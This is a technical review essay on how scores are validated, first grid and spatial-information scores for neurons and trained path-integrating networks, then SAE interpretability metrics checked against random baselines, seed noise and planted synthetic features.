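| Neurons | Criterion for spatial information | Pass it | Pass ANOVA | Pass both | Expected if unrelated |
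|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rat | permutation test | 74.0% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| rat | above 0.25 | 66.9% | 83.5% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| human | permutation test | 15.5% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
| human | above 0.25 | 10.1% | 14.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The two statistics mostly pick the same human neurons when permutation tests are used. With the fixed cutoff, though, a human neuron above 0.25 bits is no more likely to pass ANOVA than any other. One likely reason is that neurons with few spikes get high scores by accident, as in the single-spike example. Shuffling corrects for this because the shuffled versions of such a neuron score just as high.

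How strict a fixed cutoff is also depends on how the researcher computes the tuning curve. Smaller bins raise spatial information and lower the F-statistic, and smoothing does the opposite. A cutoff of 0.25 may therefore be stricter in one laboratory than in another. Zhang and colleagues found permutation tests more stable under these changes, but even weakly tuned neurons can pass them, and most of the rat neurons do.

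Far more rat neurons than human neurons pass under every choice in the table. The largest F-statistic was about 400 in rats and 3.1 in humans. It is less certain that this gap reflects a difference between species, because the rats ran for water while the patients had to remember where objects were.

### Scoring a grid

The grid score measures whether a rate map has the symmetry of a grid cell's lattice. The calculation starts by sliding a copy of the map over the original and recording how well the two match at each displacement. The result is a second map, the autocorrelogram, with a peak at the centre, where the copy lies exactly on the original. For a grid cell, six more peaks surround it. The researcher cuts out a ring containing these peaks, rotates it, and computes the correlation $r$ between the rotated ring and the original:

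$$\text{grid score}=\frac{r_{60}+r_{120}}{2}-\frac{r_{30}+r_{90}+r_{150}}{3}$$

where the subscripts are angles in degrees. Six evenly spaced peaks line up again after a turn of 60° or 120°, but fall into the gaps after a turn of 30°, 90° or 150°. These are the scores for idealised patterns, if the values around the ring rise and fall as a pure wave:

| Pattern of firing | $r_{60}$ and $r_{120}$ | $r_{30}$ and $r_{150}$ | $r_{90}$ | Grid score |
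|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangular lattice | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| three fields in an equilateral triangle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| square lattice | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The second row shows why a pattern that never repeats can get a high score. Three fields at the corners of an equilateral triangle have three displacements between them, and each counts in both directions. This produces a ring of six equally distant peaks, 60° apart, as a full lattice does near the centre. The score tests for symmetry in that ring, and a lattice differs from a single triangle only further out.

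### Over 11,000 networks trained to track position

Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration. Several studies reported that artificial networks develop grid cells when they learn this task. For example, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, *Neuron*) states in its highlights that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

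Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how general this is. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step, to convert a series of velocities into positions in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the optimiser and how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. Most networks learned the task, but few had such a unit.

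Whether grid cells appeared depended on the form of the output. Some networks had to output coordinates, while others had to predict the activity of artificial place cells, each of which responds around its own spot. No grid cells appeared with coordinates, or with place cells whose response was a simple Gaussian bump. They appeared when the bump had a trough around it, which real place cells lack, and then almost only in a version called a difference of softmaxes. Schaeffer and colleagues found this version in the code of earlier studies whose text described a difference of Gaussians.

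*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) explains why the trough matters. It treats the problem as pattern formation, in which a unit comes to resemble the strongest repeating pattern in the outputs the network must predict. Bumps with a trough have a preferred spacing, which Gaussian bumps lack, and three waves with that spacing, running in directions 60° apart, add up to a triangular lattice.

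The width of the bump therefore sets the grid spacing, so the model does not predict that spacing. Grid cells in the brain form several modules, groups of cells that share a spacing and orientation, but almost every network in the sweep had only one spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells a realistic variety of widths and numbers of fields, the networks still learned to track position but had no grid cells.

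### How much of the dispute is about the cutoff?

Neuroscientists have used cutoffs of about 0.3 to 0.35 for grid cells, and earlier studies of artificial networks used 0.3 or 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues used a much stricter cutoff of 0.8, but they required only one unit in a network to pass it, which is very lenient. If one unit in 1,000 passes by chance, a network with 1,024 independent units has a 64% chance of containing at least one that passes. The strict cutoff lowers the share of networks with "possible" grid cells and the single-unit requirement raises it, so the share is hard to interpret on its own.

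Comparing the scores with those of filtered noise reduces this problem. The researcher fills a map with random numbers, smooths it, and usually sets negative values to zero. The resulting blobs have a typical size and spacing, so a few will form a rough triangle or hexagon by chance. Both sides of the dispute accept this comparison. Sorscher and colleagues had used it to argue that the grid-like units Banino and colleagues reported in 2018 were no more hexagonal than smoothed noise. That earlier disagreement was about the cutoff, because units can pass 0.37 without scoring higher than noise does.

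The later dispute is mostly about training choices. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) compares whole distributions of scores. Networks trained with Gaussian bumps scored lower than filtered noise for almost every amount of smoothing, while the best difference-of-softmaxes networks scored higher than most of the noise, especially at the top of the range. Lowering the cutoff would let in more units from the Gaussian networks, but even more noise.

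Both the cutoff and the choice of settings affect the headline claim that networks "almost never" develop grid cells. A sweep restricted to the best difference-of-softmaxes settings would have found grid cells in a far higher share of networks. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those known to work, which favours grid cells, but no sweep can give a single probability that a network trained on this task will develop them.

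### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, reply that all this agrees with their theory, since grid cells emerge robustly when, and only when, the theory predicts them. This is a fair defence of the theory against the charge that the results are arbitrary. It gives less support to the broader claim that path integration produces grid cells, because the theory concerns the outputs the network must predict. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the 2019 study also obtained grid cells in networks that received no velocity inputs.

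They also dispute that the theory's predictions hold. For differences of Gaussians, the theory allows grid cells only in a narrow range of settings. As predicted, none appeared outside that range. Within it, only one of 1,086 training runs outscored the difference-of-softmaxes networks, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed scored poorly. Outscoring the best-known recipe is a demanding test, but most of the difference-of-Gaussians networks also did no better than filtered noise. Meeting the theory's condition therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for grid cells.

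The two sides disagree about how precisely the width of the bumps must be set. Schaeffer writes in a summary of the 2022 work that changing it from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm eliminates the grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues reported that grid cells persist between 11 and 13 cm. The only difference Schaeffer and colleagues could find in the published settings was network size (1,024 versus 4,096 units). They repeated their sweep from 8 to 20 cm with 4,096 units and again found that small changes mattered, so the disagreement is unresolved.

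In one case the conclusion depends on the choice of score. The theory predicts that keeping activity above zero favours triangular lattices over square ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to an activation function that does this, grid scores rose, but a version of the score for square lattices, based on rotations of 90°, rose even more in the same networks. The usual grid score alone would have seemed to support the theory.

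### What a unit's grid score leaves out

Other training objectives also produce grid cells. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) obtains clear triangular lattices in a network that tracks position accurately. The network's training objective includes a term that keeps distances between internal states proportional to distances in space, and the lattices disappear without that term.

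Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that grids are an effective way to represent information in general. Alternatively, the criterion for "grid-like" may be too easy to meet. A comparison with filtered noise could help distinguish these explanations.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the literature and are more optimistic than Schaeffer and colleagues. They conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if training combines path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological constraints such as low, nonnegative firing rates, though the exact constraints are still unclear. They don't consider the need for fine-tuning fatal, since the brain could use the right settings, and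 they worry more about the unrealistic place cells.

According to their review, models that only encode position, without path integration, can produce good triangular lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other. In the brain, the grid cells of a module all share one orientation, and models reproduce this when they also have to path integrate. The grid score is the same for a lattice at any orientation, so a count of high-scoring units can't distinguish the two kinds of population. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the orientations of different units.

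A high grid score also does not establish that a network uses its grid cells to track position. Dorrell and Whittington discuss two studies of trained networks that can still track position without their grid cells. Units with striped rate maps seem to track position in these networks.

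## Checking a score against random baselines and its own noise

Filtered noise is a useful baseline for grid scores because it contains no grid. Scores for SAEs also need a baseline, along with an estimate of how much they vary across repeated measurements. Without both, we can't tell whether a score of 0.85 reflects what the network learned, the text it processed, or luck.

In a well-known 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations, and the usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with the language model BERT. Its weights were randomised, so it contained nothing about film reviews, yet some of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 review sentences at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of correlations tested should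 remove this result, as it would have for the salmon. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on four altered versions:

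| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | all weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | all weights |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | the vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

They drew each weight matrix in the re-randomised versions from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance, which keeps the weights at a realistic size. The control uses the trained weights, but a word such as "tasks" enters the network as a different vector each time, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

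Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then judged, by the fuzzing method, whether marked tokens fit the explanation. These judgments were scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. Trained and random versions had similar AUCs in many settings, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot this comparison as curves, but individual latents from the largest model illustrate the scale. Sixteen randomly chosen latents from the trained version average 0.85, and five from the control's early layers average 0.51.

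The similarity held for SAEs of different widths and for some trained on ten times as much text. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks similarly well. One standard measure, the share of the model's predictive performance that remains after reconstruction, isn't useful for this comparison because a random network predicts badly with or without an SAE. The conference version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings", a qualification its title omits.

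Another measure did separate the versions. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate a latent most strongly, added up its activation on each vocabulary token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. A latent that fires on only one vocabulary token has an entropy of zero.

| Version | Automated score | Entropy over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises with depth |
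| Random weights | similar to trained | low in all layers |
| Control | near guessing | high in all layers |

Among the sixteen trained examples, entropy averages 0.14 in the first half of the network and 0.52 in the second. One of the later latents fires on the first parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.90. Latents from random networks tend to fire on a single word, such as "tasks", "small" or "Christian", at any depth. The random-network latents that fire on more tokens usually have worse explanations, whereas some latents in the trained model combine high entropy with a high AUC. The control also has high entropy, so entropy is not a measure of quality by itself and is useful only alongside the automated score.

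### An empty score, or real structure in the text?

The control is strong evidence that the automated score doesn't just reward any plausible sentence, because the same judge and procedure gave latents without a consistent pattern a score close to guessing. A flaw in the test's format, such as the leak that Chen found in fuzzing, would probably have raised the control's score as well.

The other reading is that random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. A random network still receives the same vector, or nearly the same, each time "tasks" occurs. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

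$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The features have new directions, but $z$ is unchanged, so an SAE may still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network can even make its inputs look sparser. They did not determine whether preserved or added sparsity explains more of the language-model results.

This second reading fits the evidence much better. A latent that fires only on "tasks" is interpretable and should score well, but a high score doesn't show that the latent reveals something the network learned. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

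The baseline also changes how impressive a trained model's score looks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in small groups of a model's own dimensions, without an SAE, and repeats the search on models with random weights:

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Share of the trained score's excess over 0.5 that the random model reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
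| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between token embeddings that remain even when the weights are random. A cutoff of 0.75 removes most of these scores. None of the 175 candidates passed it in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 passed in random Mistral.

Papers often compare a score with 0.5 instead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated score of 0.866 for neurons in a sparse network and 0.605 for those in a dense one with the same loss. It describes a smaller dense network's 0.565 as barely above chance, since neurons are active on half of the judge's test examples. The comparison between the trained networks is informative, but showing that training made the neurons interpretable requires comparing their score with that of an untrained sparse network, rather than with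 the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Which baseline is appropriate depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to randomise a network, and the same logic applies to the SAE:

| What to randomise | What a higher score on the original supports |
|---|---|
| All of the network's weights | training the network mattered |
| All weights except the embeddings | the layers add something to the embeddings |
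| One block of layers | training that block mattered |
| The axes, by a random rotation | the individual units are special |
| The SAE's weights | training the SAE mattered |

A single random network is a weak baseline. If a researcher scores $R$ random networks and $m$ of them do at least as well as the trained one, a simple p-value is $(m+1)/(R+1)$, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) sets its noise floors from only seven control scores and reports that some floors are above every control score and others are below several. Such inconsistency is expected, because with seven normally distributed scores the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate.

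### What the SAEBench scores measure

Most papers on SAEs compare one SAE with another on the same trained network. The usual tool is SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes these six:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | how accurately a classifier that sees only the $k$ most informative latents can sort texts by, for example, language or profession (5 data sets) |
| sae-probes | the same, with 113 data sets and a more carefully tuned classifier |
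| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | how much of a classifier's unwanted reliance on an attribute disappears after removal of the $N$ latents most associated with it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | how much more the removal of $N$ latents damages the classifier for one class than those for related classes |
| Automated interpretability | how often a language model, given an explanation, correctly predicts whether a text activates the latent |
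| RAVEL | whether changing latents edits one fact about an entity ("cause") and leaves the others alone ("isolation") |

The sae-probes test comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAEs with simpler methods. The automated score is plain accuracy, as the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) shows, so a false alarm lowers the score as much as a miss does.

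As an example of SCR, suppose a classifier learns to recognise doctors from data in which all the doctors are men. It gets 60% right on balanced data, where a classifier trained without the bias gets 90%. If removing the SAE's ten best latents for gender raises the biased classifier to 70%, the removal closes a third of the gap, so SCR is 0.33.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. Most SAEs have two sets of weights. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tried three baselines:

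- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random, but the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time:

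| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, best latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's summary). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that a high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

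The claim that the baselines match the fully trained SAE is too strong. The paper's summary uses the best baseline for each task, so its scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for RAVEL come from different SAEs. Across three layers, two designs and all the baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the other comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

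The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction. Training can choose the perpendicular direction, so the result can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a near-exact match but still allows substantial learning. Their better evidence is a tighter limit of 0.95, which cuts the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

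Freezing the decoder also leaves alone what some of the scores measure. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder of an SAE, and also tested an SAE in which both parts were random but the number of active latents was the same:

| Score | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | Everything random |
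|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability can't support any claim about the directions in a dictionary, but they do distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues' result for a frozen encoder is consistent with this, since only about 30% of its latents had an automated score above 0.7. A random SAE still gets 0.74 on both probing tests because, with thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Someone who expected 0.5 could easily mistake that score for a weak but meaningful result.

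The floor for RAVEL is harder to guess. In one run on Llama 3 8B, the frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at 0.50, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because the headline score averages "cause" and "isolation", so an edit that changes nothing gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because hardly any edits worked rather than because random parts are as good as trained ones.

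### Scoring the same SAE five times

A fixed SAE's score varies between runs because the tests sample texts and latents at random and train new classifiers. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one public SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the results is noise in the test.

If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two SAEs with the same true score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2\,s$. If $s$ were exact, 95% of such differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt2\,s$, or $2.77s$. But five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the correct multiplier comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

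$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776\times\sqrt2\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This is the smallest difference that a researcher should take seriously after scoring each SAE once.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
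| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A difference of 0.01 between two SAEs is reliable on sae-probes, which measures how well a few latents identify a concept. On SCR at top 500, which measures how much bias disappears after 500 latents are removed, the difference would have to be nine times as large, or a quarter of the average score. On TPP at top 50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Part of SCR's noise may come from its formula, because dividing by the gap between two classifiers magnifies small errors. In the doctors example, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes SCR by 0.03.

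RAVEL's average varies far less between runs than its "cause" component does. The "isolation" component is just as noisy as "cause", with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the average can be this steady only if the two components' errors nearly cancel. Apparently, runs whose edits change the target fact more often also disturb the other facts more often.

Averaging several runs makes smaller differences reliable. With $S$ runs for each SAE, Chanin's formula for the smallest reliable difference is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, which gives about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula and would make researchers overconfident. For SCR at top 500, five runs would reduce the smallest reliable difference from 0.086 to about 0.03.

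The automated score in this table averages 1,000 latents, and many studies use fewer. With 200 latents, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.010, so two scores must differ by nearly 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise, even if that estimate is exact. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents and scored each SAE once, so their scores of 0.90 and 0.88 are not evidence that the SAEs differ or that they are equal.

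Noise affects counts as well as averages. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) accounts for this by counting a weight only if its average score over ten held-out text samples is reliably above 0.75. About 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights pass in two sparse models, compared with 1% in a similar dense model and almost none in a pretrained one. Scoring noise is unlikely to explain differences this large.

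### Retraining adds more noise

Measuring how much a score depends on the training run requires scoring SAEs from several runs, not scoring one SAE repeatedly. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) pushed a model's activations along a direction from an SAE and measured how much of a known effect this recovered. The directions from all 15 SAEs recovered more than a random direction of the same length, which recovered 13.4%. But the amount recovered varied by up to 18.4 percentage points between SAEs that differed only in their training seed. It also depended on the strength of the push, and with a stronger push the random direction recovered 48%.

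Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds can reconstruct well without learning similar directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the directions they learn with those in random dictionaries. In some runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between the learned dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random level.

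### Scores that fall during training

A score that measures the quality of an SAE should generally rise as the SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points along the way. Reconstruction, both probing tests and automated interpretability improved throughout, but SCR and TPP often got worse:

| Score | Change per billion tokens, across the four SAEs |
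|---|---|
| TPP, top 10 | +0.010 to +0.039 |
| TPP, top 50 | −0.048 to −0.021 |
| TPP, top 500 | −0.062 to −0.026 |
| SCR, top 10, two of the SAEs | −0.065 and −0.033 |

At the steeper rate, SCR at top 10 would fall by about 0.09 over the run, three times its smallest reliable difference. TPP rises or falls depending on the number of latents $N$ that the researcher removes, so the choice of $N$ can determine whether training appears to help.

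A falling score might still be accurate, because an SAE can get better at reconstruction while getting worse at isolating concepts, for instance through feature absorption. But on artificial data with known features, Chanin found that SCR with large $N$ ranks better SAEs lower, so a fault in the score is the more likely explanation in that case. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all.

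### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most new designs are small variations on old ones, so a useful benchmark has to detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three seeds, and scored them at nine points during training. He then split the variance in each of 34 metrics into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one point to the next.

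Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven metrics. In simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 runs. Four of the seven are basic measures of reconstruction and live latents, and the other three are sae-probes at $k=1$, sae-probes at $k=5$, and RAVEL's average.

Seven is itself the result of a strict cutoff. Another twelve metrics had a share between 10% and 20%. Noise exceeds 10% only about 2% of the time, so fewer than one of the 34 metrics should do so by chance. The simulation also treats the nine scores from one training run as independent, although they share whatever luck that run had. It is safer to compare the variants using one average per run:

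$$F = \frac{3\times\text{variance between variants}}{\text{variance between seeds}}$$

Differences between variants account for 25% of the variance in RAVEL's average and differences between seeds for 26%, so $F$ is about 2.9, short of the 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Its rankings of the four variants also barely agree from seed to seed, with an average correlation of 0.20. RAVEL's average fails this test, while TPP passes at both top 2 and top 500. But TPP at top 500 falls during training, so a score can be consistent without measuring quality.

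The metrics also rank the same SAEs differently. Chanin found that the average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar variants. Even within sparse probing, the rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4. A researcher who tries several metrics on similar SAEs can therefore usually find one that favours the new design.

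The 0.08 correlation could reflect noise rather than a difference in what the metrics measure. The median metric's rankings from different seeds had a correlation of only about 0.10 with each other, and rankings this unstable can't closely match those of another metric. Each correlation is also based on just four SAEs. More training runs would help separate real disagreement from noise.

### The order of the checks

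It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new SAEs, since a score that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

1. **Find the score for guessing.** For accuracy, this is 0.5 only if half the test examples are active. If 10 of 14 are silent, always answering "silent" scores 0.71.
2. **Score one SAE five times.** Every later comparison needs the smallest reliable difference. This took Chanin roughly ten GPU-hours per SAE for all six tests.
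3. **Shuffle the decoder, then randomise the whole SAE.** Keep the number of active latents the same. If shuffling leaves the score unchanged, the score says nothing about the dictionary's directions.
4. **Train SAEs with frozen parts.** Use the same data and settings as for the real one, and several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours for each SAE, and they advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict.
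5. **Train SAEs on randomised networks.** A claim about what the network learned needs this check, but a claim that a latent has a good explanation doesn't. For the largest Pythia model, each randomised version took Heap and colleagues about 70 GPU-hours.
6. **Retrain the SAEs under comparison from at least three seeds, and score them during training.** A claim that one design is better than another should rest on differences between designs that exceed those between seeds, on a score that doesn't fall as training proceeds.

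## Calibrating a score on planted features

A score can measure the wrong thing even if it beats its random baseline, gives the same result on every run and rises throughout training. To rule this out, a researcher needs units whose correct interpretation is known. It is known for the output units of a classifier, but not for the latents of a language model's SAE. Researchers therefore invent a set of features, generate artificial activations from them and train an SAE on those activations. The SAE receives only the activations, so the researcher can compare the latents it learned with the features used to generate them.

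### How to build the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, published a data set of this kind called SynthSAEBench-16k. Each sample stands for a language model's activations on one token. The recipe has six steps:

1. **Directions.** Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and push them slightly apart. With 21 times as many features as dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. A feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.
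2. **Frequencies.** Give each feature a probability $p$ of firing, from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The probabilities fall off as a power of the feature's rank, much as word frequencies do.
3. **Correlations.** For each sample, draw a normally distributed number for every feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest. Correlations between these numbers make some features fire together.
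4. **Hierarchy.** Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire. "Golden retriever" requires "dog", for example, and "dog" rules out "bird".
5. **Strengths.** Give each firing feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
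6. **Sum.** Multiply each firing feature's direction by its strength and add everything up, plus a fixed offset.

Samples contain 34 active features on average, so the true L0 is 34. Most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy. With the published settings, the step 3 numbers for two features typically have a correlation of only about 0.05.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in these data, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training an SAE of this size takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

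### Right directions, wrong firings

Because the planted features are known, SynthSAEBench can measure separately whether the SAE's directions are right and whether its latents fire at the right times.

For directions, it pairs every latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left|w_j\cdot d_{m(j)}\right|$$

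Here $L$ is the number of latents, and the unit vectors $w_j$ and $d_{m(j)}$ are the directions of latent $j$ and its partner. MCC stands for "mean correlation coefficient", but the score measures cosine similarity between matched directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score up to about 0.15, because with 16,384 features to choose from, any direction is slightly aligned with at least one.

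To score firings, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction and average the F1 over latents. They also report how many distinct features the latents match, because several latents can share a feature.

The two measures favour different L0 values. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 samples. With a low L0, its latent fires on 80 of these and on nothing else. With a higher L0, it fires on all 100 but also on 60 samples without the feature.

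| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | same |
| high | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | same |

Extra firings lower F1 but don't affect the matched cosine. Across five types of SAE trained with L0 values from 15 to 45, Chanin found that the matched cosine rose gently with L0 or levelled off. F1 fell steadily in four types and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 in the fifth. A peak below the true L0 of 34 makes sense because some of the 34 or so features active at once are among the 12,288 that the SAE has no room for.

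The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting when features fire, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Part of the gap may come from thresholds, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned one for each classifier but counted any latent activation above zero as a firing.

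Choosing an SAE by explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, would have favored one that recovered the planted features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from their first few latents alone, had the best F1 and matched cosine but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but did poorly on both F1 and matched cosine. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more variance while their F1 and matched cosine fell, apparently because they had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between features.

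### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, had earlier used smaller planted data sets to study L0. One has five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They started a second SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative.

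Reconstruction error causes this, as a small example shows. Suppose features 0 and 1 are perpendicular and have a strength of 1 when active, and the SAE can afford only one latent on inputs that contain feature 1. Feature 0 is also present on a share $q$ of these inputs. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 0, the average squared error is

$$q\,(1-\sin 2\theta) + (1-q)\sin^2\theta$$

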